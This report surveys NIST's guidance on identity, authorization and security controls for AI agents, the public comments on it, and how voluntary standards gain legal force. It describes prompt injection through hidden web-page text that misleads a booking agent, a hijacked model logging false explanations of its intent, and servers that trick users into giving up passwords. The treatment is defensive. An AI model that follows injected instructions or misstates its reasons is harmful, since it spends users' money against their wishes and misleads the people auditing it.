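According to SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), tying each action to the agent's credentials and chain of delegation would let a company trace it to the responsible person or organisation. This traces the authority for the action, but the signatures don't prove that the person approved it. The agent's signature shows that someone used the agent's key. The authorization server signs the access token, so that signature proves what the server stated about Maya's permission. Maya may have signed nothing, and a colleague may have clicked "approve" on her unlocked laptop.

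Even if Maya did approve the $600 limit, a complete set of valid signatures shows only that the $580 booking was authorised. She may have wanted a refundable room, and the hidden text on the hotel's web page may have misled the agent. Asking the model to log its intention wouldn't settle this, since a hijacked model can write a false explanation.

A service can get better evidence that a person authorized an action by asking for approval of that exact action. Agent software now often asks the user a question on the screen, and a service such as a bank can't check the answer. DeCock describes an early draft that would let a bank reject an agent's $5,000 transfer and return a signed description of it. An authorization server would then get approval from the right person, and the bank would accept only a token for that exact transfer. This would make it much harder for an agent to get approval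 for one payment and make another, though people could still approve a payment without reading the details.

### Tracing what the agent read

The explanation for Maya's hotel booking lies in the web page, which neither the tokens nor the signatures cover. Booth and colleagues therefore want to track the provenance, or origin, of prompts and other input. The scaffolding could label each piece of text as it arrives with its source, the time and a fingerprint. The record of the booking would then list everything in the model's input at that moment:

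- Maya's request, from her own account.
- The company's travel policy, from its file store.
- The hotel's page, from the public web.

An investigator could open the saved page and find the sentence that told the agent to book the non-refundable rate. A fingerprint alone wouldn't be enough if the hotel had since changed the page, because nobody can reconstruct a text from its fingerprint. The company would have to keep a copy of the page, which takes up space and may contain other people's private information.

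Labels can also prevent harm. The sentence was presented as company policy but came from the hotel's website, so a rule could require Maya's approval before the agent acts on it. Applying the rule requires connecting the sentence to the booking, which is difficult once a model has mixed many sources together. A list of 40 web pages shows what the model read, but not which page changed its decision.

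The labels also have to stay attached when one agent passes work to another. If the travel agent summarises the hotel's page for the payments agent, the summary may appear to come from a trusted source. A cautious system would give the summary the label of its least trusted source, as CaMeL does when it tracks all data from emails and web pages. The payments agent would then treat bank details in the summary as untrusted and check them before paying.

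## What has NIST recommended on agent identity since the comments came in?

Since comments on the concept paper closed in April 2026, NIST has given advice on agent identity mainly in two blog posts. The first, from August, warns companies against five shortcuts that many already take. The second, from October, is about designing systems that manage agents' identities. The NCCoE has also published a summary of the comments, but it has not yet built the example system it proposed in February.

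### What commenters asked for

Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, reported more than 600 formal responses in the abstract of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE published its summary of the responses in the autumn on a new online resource hub. According to NIST's August post, companies and identity vendors agree that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions. The individual comments differ on what form these should take.

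SpruceID wants agents to carry verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a recipient can check with the issuer's public key. Maya's company could sign a credential stating that her agent may book one hotel room in Denver for at most $600. The agent would keep the credential in a digital wallet and show it to a hotel that had never dealt with the company. The hotel could check the signature even if the company's server was down. This would remove one obstacle to tracing permissions between organisations.

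The hotel would still need to know that the key belonged to Maya's company. SpruceID proposes shared registries for this, which somebody would have to run and protect. For cancelled permissions, it suggests published lists that each give the status of many credentials. The hotel would download a whole list, so the company wouldn't learn which credential the hotel was checking.

SpruceID also complains that MCP's use of OAuth can require a person to approve a new connection for each agent interaction. Newer OAuth drafts let a company approve connections centrally, so this complaint applies less to a firm's regular suppliers than to organisations it hasn't dealt with before. SpruceID asked the NCCoE to run an experiment that gives an agent access to systems at several outside organisations, such as banks and hospitals, and compares OAuth with verifiable credentials on security, scalability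 and running costs. This is a good proposal, especially because SpruceID sells one of the two approaches and the results could favour the other. The NCCoE would have to widen its project to run the experiment, because the concept paper covers only agents inside an organisation.

The concept paper asks whether an agent's identity should last. SpruceID answers that the identity should be permanent and the permissions temporary. A company could then follow one agent through a year of logs, even though no permission lasted longer than a task. SpruceID would write the permissions in a language that software can analyse mathematically, such as Cedar. That would let a company prove that no combination of an agent's permissions allows it both to change a supplier's bank details and to pay that supplier. The proof would hold only for systems that enforce those rules.

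1Password puts more weight on checks that adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes. This is in tension with SpruceID's proposal, because a hotel that checks a credential without contacting anyone can't find out that the agent began behaving strangely five minutes ago. The hotel could ask the company every time, but it would then depend on the company's server. A sensible compromise would be to accept the credential alone for cheap, refundable bookings and require a live check for the rest.

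astral100 (2026), in *Re: Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked NIST to look beyond the company network. The comment accepts OAuth and SPIFFE for businesses but wants the project to add decentralised identifiers. These are identifiers, standardised by the W3C, that don't have to come from a single central authority. The holder typically proves control of one with a cryptographic key. As a working example, astral100 offers the AT Protocol, on which the social network Bluesky runs. Such an identifier could let an agent keep its identity when it moved to another provider. But a fraudster can create one as easily as an honest developer, so it establishes only that the same party has returned.

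Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, told NIST that companies should be able to trace every action to a verified person or organisation. Persona warns that attackers will use deepfakes to pass the verification. If a criminal opens an account in Maya's name, every later record can describe the agent accurately but still name the wrong person.

### Four shortcuts that NIST warns against

Bill Fisher and Galluzzo based their 27 August post on the comments and on conversations with people who build and use agents. They don't separate the two, so the post can't be used to count how many commenters held a given view. They write that most of the problems have "plagued identity management systems for decades", and that companies under pressure to show a return on AI are repeating them.

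**Sharing credentials.** An agent that logs in with its user's password leaves records that don't separate its actions from the user's. NIST considers this especially serious for payments and health records, where a company may have to prove who did what. Inside a company, the remedy is to give the agent its own identity and link it to the user's, using SPIFFE and OAuth. But an online shop has no control over the agents its customers use and may mistake an agent for the customer. The FIDO Alliance is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents their own login credentials tied to a person's identity. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easy to use.

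**Long-lived keys and tokens.** Developers often give an agent a permanent key because it is the quickest way to start a trial. The agent then carries the key through networks and tools, any of which may leak it. Many companies give credentials that last for months to agents that exist for only a few minutes. Fisher and Galluzzo want the credentials to be as short-lived as the agents, limited to one service and, where possible, bound to their holder with DPoP. This is compatible with SpruceID's permanent identity, because an agent can prove the same identity with a new credential every day.

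The August post refers readers to draft NIST guidance on managing tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines, which NIST produced with CISA for federal agencies and cloud providers, cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

Employees tend to collect permissions as they change jobs, and companies often fail to remove the old ones. A person may never open a forgotten database they can still access, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task may try it within seconds and could delete it by mistake. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend narrow permissions that match the business value and risk of the task. They also tell companies to clean up credentials elsewhere on their systems, because even an agent with few permissions may find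 and use an abandoned password.

That second piece of advice is easy to overlook, but a company that restricts its travel agent perfectly could still be exposed through an administrator's password left in a shared folder. For the permissions themselves, NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, transaction tokens and the AuthZEN interface.

Suppose Maya installs an agent on her laptop to help with presentations and runs it under her own account. The agent can then open her files and issue commands as if it were Maya. It may also store permanent keys on the laptop, and her company may have no central record that the agent exists. This is a form of credential sharing even if Maya never types her password into the agent, because the laptop treats the agent's commands as hers.

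Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people will continue to run agents locally. They recommend either secure scaffolding that limits the agent from the start or a sandbox, where the agent can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. Maya could copy one presentation into the sandbox and leave her other files outside. The sandbox has to be strong enough to keep the agent contained. NIST gives a tightly controlled container as an example of a sandbox, but Cognition had told CAISI that virtual machines separate agents more securely.

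The post names no company that suffered one of these failures and gives no figures for how common they are. Its explanation of how they happen is convincing anyway, but it doesn't rank the four for a security manager who has money to fix only one. An employee of Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, replied that people take these shortcuts because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance won't change this. It would be better for products to make the safe setup the default. NIST can't order vendors to do that, but the NCCoE could show them how in its example system.

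### Consent fatigue

The fifth shortcut is to ask a person to approve everything. Fisher and Galluzzo worry about consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without thinking, though they accept that many people see human approval as a basic control on agents.

Login systems had this problem first. Many companies require a second step after the password, such as tapping "approve" on a phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can try to log in repeatedly, sending the employee a new prompt each time. The employee may tap "approve" by mistake or to make the prompts stop. This is called MFA bombing, after multi-factor authentication. In 2022, Uber reported that an attacker had got into a contractor's account this way after the contractor refused several requests and then accepted one.

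The comparison is useful, but the problem is harder with agents. An employee who isn't logging in can safely refuse every login prompt, but Maya asked her agent to do something, and most of its requests are legitimate, so refusing them all would stop her own work. Many login systems now make the employee type a number shown on the login screen, which someone who didn't start the login won't have. That wouldn't help Maya much, since she would be at the screen and could copy the number without reading the request.

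The approvals also make the record less reliable. The company may log that Maya approved a payment when she only clicked a button to keep the agent moving. It would then have evidence of consent that she never meaningfully gave.

Requests for information can also do harm. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user questions during a task. If the server asks for a password, a user who is used to answering may type it in, and the agent can then log in as the user. The MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but a dishonest server can ignore the warning.

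NIST has no standard for this yet. It mentions one approach that AI developers are working on, approved "flight plans", which are much like the plan review Anthropic had suggested to CAISI. The advice to narrow permissions also conflicts somewhat with the advice to avoid constant approvals, since an agent that starts with less access has to ask for more. Automatic rules could handle many of those requests. For example, the company could grant read access to a sales calendar without asking Maya, but still ask her about bookings she can't cancel.

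### Does identity control what an agent does?

Readers of the August post raised the main objection. One wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Another pointed out that a company can know every agent's identity and approve every access, yet no longer know whether an agent is still doing what the user wanted, because it may switch tools or hand the job to another agent.

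The Box Commons had raised a similar point when it proposed certifying agents' behaviour and linking the certificates to insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes would have a reason to check whether the certificate predicts them. That is an improvement on a certificate that only the seller has to trust, though the insurer would need years of claims to tell whether the predictions are accurate.

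The objection is right about Maya's hotel, where the agent had permission to spend $580 and spent it on a room she didn't want. It goes too far as a general rule, because a permission can specify an action as well as a system. A hijacked agent can do very little with a token that allows one payment of 45 euros to a named shop, but if it has permission to email a client, it can write anything in the message.

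In another reply, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies proposed that a system should check an agent's authority just before each important action, and block the action if it can't establish that authority. This would catch an agent whose permission had changed since the start of the task. But checking the email to the client would also require information about what Maya meant to disclose, which a check on authority can't supply.

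Fisher and Galluzzo haven't answered in the thread, but their post offers a partial answer. They write that identity measures "help ensure" that an agent does what people expect, and they concede that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a software flaw to gain more access. Following their advice on sandboxes would also limit the damage, whatever the agent intends. In the concept paper, NIST asked separately about prompt injection and about tracking what an agent has read, so it evidently didn't expect permissions to be enough on their own.

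SpruceID defends this position more fully. It compares prompt injection to holding a photograph in front of a face-recognition camera. Designers of those systems expect some attempts to get through, so they combine detection with other safeguards. Similarly, an agent's permissions would limit what a successful injection could do, while monitoring would flag unusual actions. This is a good argument for strong identity controls, but it also implies that a company needs monitoring alongside them.

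Hushmesh, another identity company, argues in a reply that an agent's identity is only as reliable as the administrators, key storage and software of the organisation behind it. If Maya's agent works with agents from four other companies, it also depends on the administrators, key storage and software of those companies. Hushmesh concludes that agents need a new identity architecture, and is developing one. The problem is real, but replacing every company's login systems would take far longer than adapting them, and companies are deploying agents now.

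### The October post and the state of the project

Fisher and Galluzzo ended the August post by promising a sequel on the principles behind durable identity systems for agents. NIST published this second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. Harold Booth wrote it with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. Three of the four also wrote the February concept paper, whose questions the principles are meant to answer.

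The NCCoE's project still has the status "Soliciting Comments". NIST now publishes material as it becomes ready and reviews feedback continuously, with no new deadline for comments. Anyone can send comments by email or apply to join the project's "community of interest", a group that advises the NCCoE. Continuous publication suits a subject in which a protocol may change twice in a year, but it gives companies no date for finished advice.

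Galluzzo's abstract calls the demonstration "planned", but on the project page the NCCoE describes a "potential" project and asks whether a demonstration or some other product would be more useful. The NCCoE has not yet published a draft project description, which would establish what it intends to build. The project page lists no draft or final practice guide.

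## Which existing NIST security documents already apply to agents?

A company that deploys an agent this year can't wait for the NCCoE's example system, but it can use documents that NIST wrote for AI in general or for any computer system. NIST is adapting one of these, its catalogue of security controls, to AI, though it plans to cover agents last.

### From general advice to specific controls

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is the broadest of these documents. It helps an organisation decide who is responsible for an AI system, work out what could go wrong, measure those risks and act on them. In July 2024 NIST added a profile, which applies the framework to a single subject, in this case generative AI. NIST says the profile covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. Many of the risks concern what a model writes, such as false statements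 or hate speech, so the profile helps more with a chatbot's answers than with an agent's actions. NIST is revising the 2023 text and proposed a further profile for critical infrastructure in April 2026, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* notes.

The Cybersecurity Framework groups the results a security programme should achieve under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that customer service is one of the profile's examples of the first task. A company can use the profile to discover that it has no way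 to detect an agent's mistakes, but it still has to choose the remedy.

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, each with a code. AC-06, for example, requires least privilege. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sorts controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

SP 800-207, published in 2020, describes zero trust designs, in which one component decides whether to allow each request and another lets it through or blocks it. These designs suit agents because they also check requests from inside the company's network, where a hijacked agent usually works with a valid login. SP 800-207 also warned that an attacker might get a software agent to do something the attacker had no right to do. But a zero trust system would still have let Maya's agent book the hotel room, because the booking was within the agent's permissions.

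SP 800-218A is for companies that develop AI models. It extends NIST's general advice on secure software development to things such as training data and the model itself. Most businesses that deploy agents buy the model from someone else, so they would mainly use the document to question their supplier.

### How an overlay adapts the catalogue

An overlay is a version of the SP 800-53 catalogue for a particular kind of system or organisation. Its writers choose the relevant controls, change or drop requirements, and add advice on how to apply them. They can also fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often organisations must scan for vulnerabilities under control RA-05. For AI, NIST proposes scanning when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

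Anyone can write an overlay, and NIST doesn't require organisations to use the ones it writes. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Define the use case, such as a company using a language model to summarise its own files.
2. Assess the security risks that AI adds. One is model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model.
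3. Choose controls for each risk and adapt them. For model poisoning, the presentation lists 11 possible controls, including least privilege, system monitoring and supply chain checks, and leaves the list open.
4. Compare these with the controls the organisation already has, and fill the gaps.

In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI (NIST, 2026). Its two examples are a system that forecasts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. NIST worked out 11 controls in some detail. Five are already in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that follows the baseline would have to add the other six. NIST added advice to all 11 and filled in a value for RA-05, but it didn't change any control's basic requirement.

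That fits Pillitteri and Vassilev's view that the controls for AI will "largely be similar" to those for any software, but it is limited evidence about agents. NIST chose the 11 to illustrate the format and listed 48 more as candidates. Also, a predictive system typically produces a score or a forecast, and ordinary software determines what to do with it, whereas an agent chooses its own next step.

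NIST plans to cover agents in two use cases. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single agent as one that makes decisions and acts with limited human supervision, and a multi-agent system as several agents that coordinate their actions. DHInsights gives workplace assistants and coding assistants as examples of single agents. NIST designed the overlays for use together, so a company could combine the agent overlay with the one for generative AI. The multi-agent use case will need to cover messages between agents, because an overlay for one agent could treat a second agent as another source of input.

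### What NIST has finished and what it has renamed

The January outline sets out five volumes, in this order:

| Volume | Subject | Planned first draft | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | By June 2026 | Part of the January outline |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | By June 2026 | Annotated outline, January |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | 2026 or 2027 | No draft |
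| IR 8605C | AI developers | 2026 or 2027 | No draft |
| IR 8605D | Single and multiple agents | 2026 or 2027 | No draft |

NIST intends to finish all five overlays in 2027 if it has the resources. The timetable has already slipped. In June 2025 Martin Stanley of NIST expected an overlay within "six months to a year", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025). NIST published its concept paper that August and aimed for a first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the date to between April and June 2026. As of early December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing newer than that outline.

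Siskind and colleagues had asked NIST to prioritize the agent overlays, which come last in this plan. But NIST's order has a practical advantage, since an agent contains a generative model and the earlier volumes would provide much of the groundwork.

The Cybersecurity Framework's AI profile is further along. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January and held three online working sessions in April and May. It planned to release a fuller draft in 2026, but in mid-November NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments".

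That page's title reflects one of two name changes since the autumn. The Cyber AI Profile project is now the Cyber SI Profile. On 20 October NIST also renamed the overlays project, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). Documents already issued keep their titles, so searches for the profile's text must still use "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays keep their planned numbers, and the project still cites the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, instead of the November draft, SP 2400-102.

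The new abbreviation for Super Intelligence, "SI", can be confused with the "SI" in SP 800-53, which has long stood for "System and Information Integrity". Control SI-04, for example, is about monitoring any computer system.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It handles 2,000 requests a day. NIST hasn't yet published its adaptations of its controls for agents, so the examples below show only one reasonable way to apply them in four areas.

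The basic rule of least privilege (access control AC-06) carries over to agents unchanged. An agent that gives refunds doesn't need to change prices or open payroll records, just as a clerk doing the same job doesn't. NIST explicitly extends this rule to AI agents in its outline.

The shop has to adapt what it limits when an agent handles refunds. On an ordinary refund page, the program checks that the customer returned the item within 30 days, and pleading doesn't change the result. An agent may be persuaded to make an exception, so the shop should keep those conditions in ordinary code that checks every refund the agent requests. The code could also send money only to the original card and stop refunds once they reach $5,000 in a day.

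**Logging (AU-02, event logging).** The shop still records each refund's time, order, amount and issuing account. With ordinary software, that may be enough to explain a mistake, because an engineer can enter the same data again and follow the code. But an agent may refuse a refund one day and grant it the next in response to the same message. The shop therefore also needs to log the customer's message, everything else the agent read, its tool calls, and the versions of the model and its instructions. It needs to log refusals too, or it won't notice if the agent is turning away customers who deserve a refund.

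**Change management (CM-03, configuration change control, and CM-04, impact analyses).** One person proposes a change, another reviews it, and the shop tests it and keeps the old version. This still applies to agents, but more things count as a change. Adding "be generous to loyal customers" to the agent's instructions could cost the shop more money than a month of programming errors. The supplier may also update the model while the shop changes nothing. NIST warns in its advice on CM-04 that minor configuration changes can significantly alter the behaviour of predictive AI, and the same is likely true of agents.

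Testing also has to change, because a single pass no longer means much. Suppose a new version wrongly grants a certain kind of refund 1% of the time. One test would miss the fault 99% of the time. If the tests are independent, 100 would still miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the shop would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If all 2,000 daily requests were of this kind, the fault would produce about 20 wrong refunds a day. The shop therefore has to decide what error rate it can accept.

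**Incident response (IR-04, incident handling).** The shop still needs to know who is in charge, preserve the evidence, contain the damage and restore normal service. But an agent can cause an incident without a break-in. If it misreads a new returns policy and pays out 300 refunds, every login is valid, so an alarm for intruders would not go off. The shop needs an alarm for unusual refund totals and a switch that stops refunds but lets the agent keep answering questions.

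An agent's mistakes are also harder to fix than a faulty line of code, which a programmer can correct and then show that the fault is gone. The shop can reword the agent's instructions or add a rule outside the model, but if it rewords the instructions, it can show only that the mistake has become rarer.

The overlays may also help least with incident response. According to the pension association NCTR, NIST's August 2025 concept paper treats incident response as already in place at organisations. The January outline includes no incident-response control. A company with a good plan for stolen passwords could easily have no plan for an authorised agent that gives away money.

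### Do these documents fit agents and small firms?

One criticism is that NIST wrote most of this material for software that behaves predictably. NIST partly agrees, writing in the concept paper that AI systems "introduce different security challenges than traditional software", as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The January outline contains two examples of the problem. SI-10(03), one of the 48 candidates, requires a system to respond to invalid input in a predictable and documented way. The shop can require this of the code that checks refunds, but can't promise it for the model. For SI-03(08), a control for detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That makes sense for a system that takes sensor readings, but it would be poor advice for an agent, because a customer's legitimate request and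 a hostile instruction may both be ordinary English. The agent overlay will need different advice, even if the control stays the same.

The amount of material is a bigger problem for small firms. NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlays has already implemented the moderate baseline, which contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. A bank may have a department for this, but a shop with ten employees probably doesn't and would have to work through the baseline before the overlay made much sense. ACT, the app developers' association, had already warned CAISI about guidance designed around the largest companies' resources.

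Even specialists want the material to be easier to use. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in January discussed the profile's stability, the need for consistent terms, and practical aids such as worked use cases. Pillitteri and Vassilev also acknowledge that security guidelines for AI are "often very high-level" and that organisations need guidelines they can assess consistently.

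When NIST introduced the overlays, it argued that organisations "don't have to start from scratch". They can keep the staff, procedures and assessment methods they already use for SP 800-53. This argument is strong for a federal agency or a large company. If the refund agent had a separate security system, two teams might each assume that the other was responsible for the agent's password. The argument is weaker for a firm that has never used SP 800-53, because it has nothing to reuse.

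NIST also tells organisations that they can use as many or as few of its suggestions as suit them, but they still have to read enough to choose. A small organisation would benefit more from a short list of agent controls that it could use without the full baseline. NIST has left room for this, since it asked in January for alternatives to the moderate baseline and intends to revisit its assumption that organisations use it.

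## Can a voluntary NIST standard bind a business?

A voluntary NIST standard cannot bind a business by itself. A company breaks no law by ignoring everything the initiative publishes. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells its clients that NIST's work on agents consists of initiatives that "are not binding regulations". A legal duty has to come from somebody else, such as an agency that writes a standard into its contracts or a court that uses one to judge whether a company was careful. NIST's older security documents have gained force in both ways, and a standard for agents could too.

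### Government contracts

The clearest precedent is NIST's SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. NIST can't make anyone follow it, but the Pentagon's standard contract terms require suppliers that hold such information to follow it and to pass the requirement on to their subcontractors.

A supplier that promises to comply and doesn't can owe the government a lot of money. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for compliance with SP 800-171. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

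An agency could treat an agent standard the same way once a finished one exists to cite. Siskind and colleagues asked for roughly this in their answer to CAISI. This approach would reach only companies that sell to the government, directly or through another supplier. But those include most of the large AI developers, and a developer that builds a security feature for federal customers may well sell it to everyone.

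### Banks, hospitals and other regulated firms

Supervisors can give weight to a standard without making it compulsory. Until August 2025, US bank regulators provided a tool that banks could use to assess their cybersecurity. When the regulators retired it, they referred banks to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, among other resources. A bank may use something else, but it has to be able to defend that choice to an examiner who probably knows NIST's framework best.

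Congress gave hospitals a more direct incentive in 2021. When the health department sets a fine for a breach of its security rules, it has to consider whether the hospital had followed recognised security practices, including NIST's, for the previous 12 months. Following them can reduce the fine but isn't required, and a hospital that hadn't followed them doesn't pay extra.

The position is less clear for agents in banks. According to Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, the supervisory letter SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on managing model risk. A bank that lets an agent move money must still operate safely and control its suppliers. But the exclusion leaves examiners with less guidance for assessing agents, and NIST's would be an obvious choice.

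### What Texas and Colorado reward

Some states give legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to companies that follow a recognised framework. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies that suffer a data breach defend themselves against certain lawsuits by showing that their written cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

Texas has a narrower version for AI. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation it finds through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI. The profile matters only to this defence. A company that finds the violation through adversarial testing or a customer complaint has a defence even if it didn't follow NIST's guidance.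 The law also presumes that companies used reasonable care until someone shows otherwise, whether or not they followed it.

The defence refers to the "most recent version" of the profile. NIST has no power to regulate, but it could revise the profile and so change what a Texas company has to do to use the defence, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

But it would seldom help a company whose agent makes a mistake, because the Texas law hardly covers mistakes. Most of its bans on private companies depend on intent, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The law would almost certainly not cover an agent that pays the wrong supplier by accident. Only the attorney general can enforce the bans, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that can't be fixed. A technical specification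 for agents' credentials also might not count as a "risk management framework".

Colorado went further than Texas but replaced its law before it took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and offered a defence to those that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and found and fixed their own violations. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of care, the compulsory risk programme and the affirmative defences among the things the new law removed. The law firm thinks losing the defences matters less than it sounds. That seems right, since a company has less need of a defence when the duty is gone too.

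The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. A company that uses an agent to rank job applicants would have to tell them, explain a rejection within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, let them ask for a person to reconsider. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years. A NIST format for agents' logs could make those records easier to keep, but using it would no longer give a company a legal defence.

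### Lawsuits over what was reasonable

Most negligence claims against businesses don't depend on any AI law. The court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence of what careful companies do, but whether the company followed it doesn't settle the question.

In the classic US case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather forecast, and few other tugs carried one. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that the owners were still at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and obvious precaution. A company that gives an agent unlimited access to its bank account could lose a lawsuit for the same reason, even if its competitors do the same and NIST has published nothing on it. A company that fully follows a NIST guideline can also lose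 if it knew of a danger that the guideline didn't cover.

A company that claims to meet a voluntary standard risks breaking consumer-protection law if the claim is misleading. Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold software to dental practices and advertised that it encrypted patients' records to industry standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that the software used a weaker method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends, and the company agreed in 2016 to pay $250,000. No law had required the company to use NIST's standard, but the FTC objected that it had let customers believe its product was as good. A seller that describes its agent as "NIST-compliant" takes a similar risk, which is greater while nobody can say exactly what an agent would have to do to comply.

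### Contracts and insurance

Businesses can also bind one another to a standard by contract. Shops that take card payments follow a security standard, PCI DSS, mainly because their contracts with banks and card networks require it. A hospital could likewise refuse to buy a scheduling agent unless the supplier promises to use short-lived credentials and to report incidents within a day. If the supplier breaks the promise, the hospital can sue for breach of contract without having to prove that the supplier was careless.

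Contracts also decide who pays, within limits. A large software company may insist that its customers cover any legal claims its product causes. But Colorado's new law voids clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts, so Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts at once. Under the law, courts will divide liability by relative fault, and a developer generally won't be liable if the customer used the system in a way it wasn't meant to be used. The documentation that comes with an agent may therefore matter as much as the contract.

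An insurer can make a security measure a condition of cover, and can cancel the policy if the customer's answers were false. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack on an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy. An application question about whether every agent has its own identity would work the same way. Insurers still have little claims history for agents, so for some time they are likely to base their questions more on published guidance than on evidence about what reduces losses.

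### Who answers for what an agent does

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for someone else. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because software can't owe duties or be sued. US contract law has a separate term, "electronic agent", for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The term predates language models by two decades.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So if a furniture maker's purchasing agent orders 100 oak boards from a timber merchant's sales agent, the furniture maker can't escape the contract just because no employee saw the order.

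The question is harder if the furniture maker's agent orders 1,000 boards by mistake. The official comments on the model law treat such a program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law to them. A court might release the furniture maker under ordinary contract law if the merchant obviously knew that the order was a mistake.

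One provision gives an agreed standard direct legal effect. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo the effect of a mistaken message that the other would have caught by following the procedure. The furniture maker and the merchant might agree that their agents will confirm any order more than twice the usual size. If the merchant's agent then skips its part of the check, the furniture maker has a good argument for cancelling the order for 1,000 boards. NIST couldn't impose such a procedure, but it could describe one that thousands of companies put into their contracts.

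### Amazon and Perplexity

These rules assume that both sides are willing to deal with software, but Amazon isn't willing to deal with other companies' software. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon under the user's own account. Amazon had already told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

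Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

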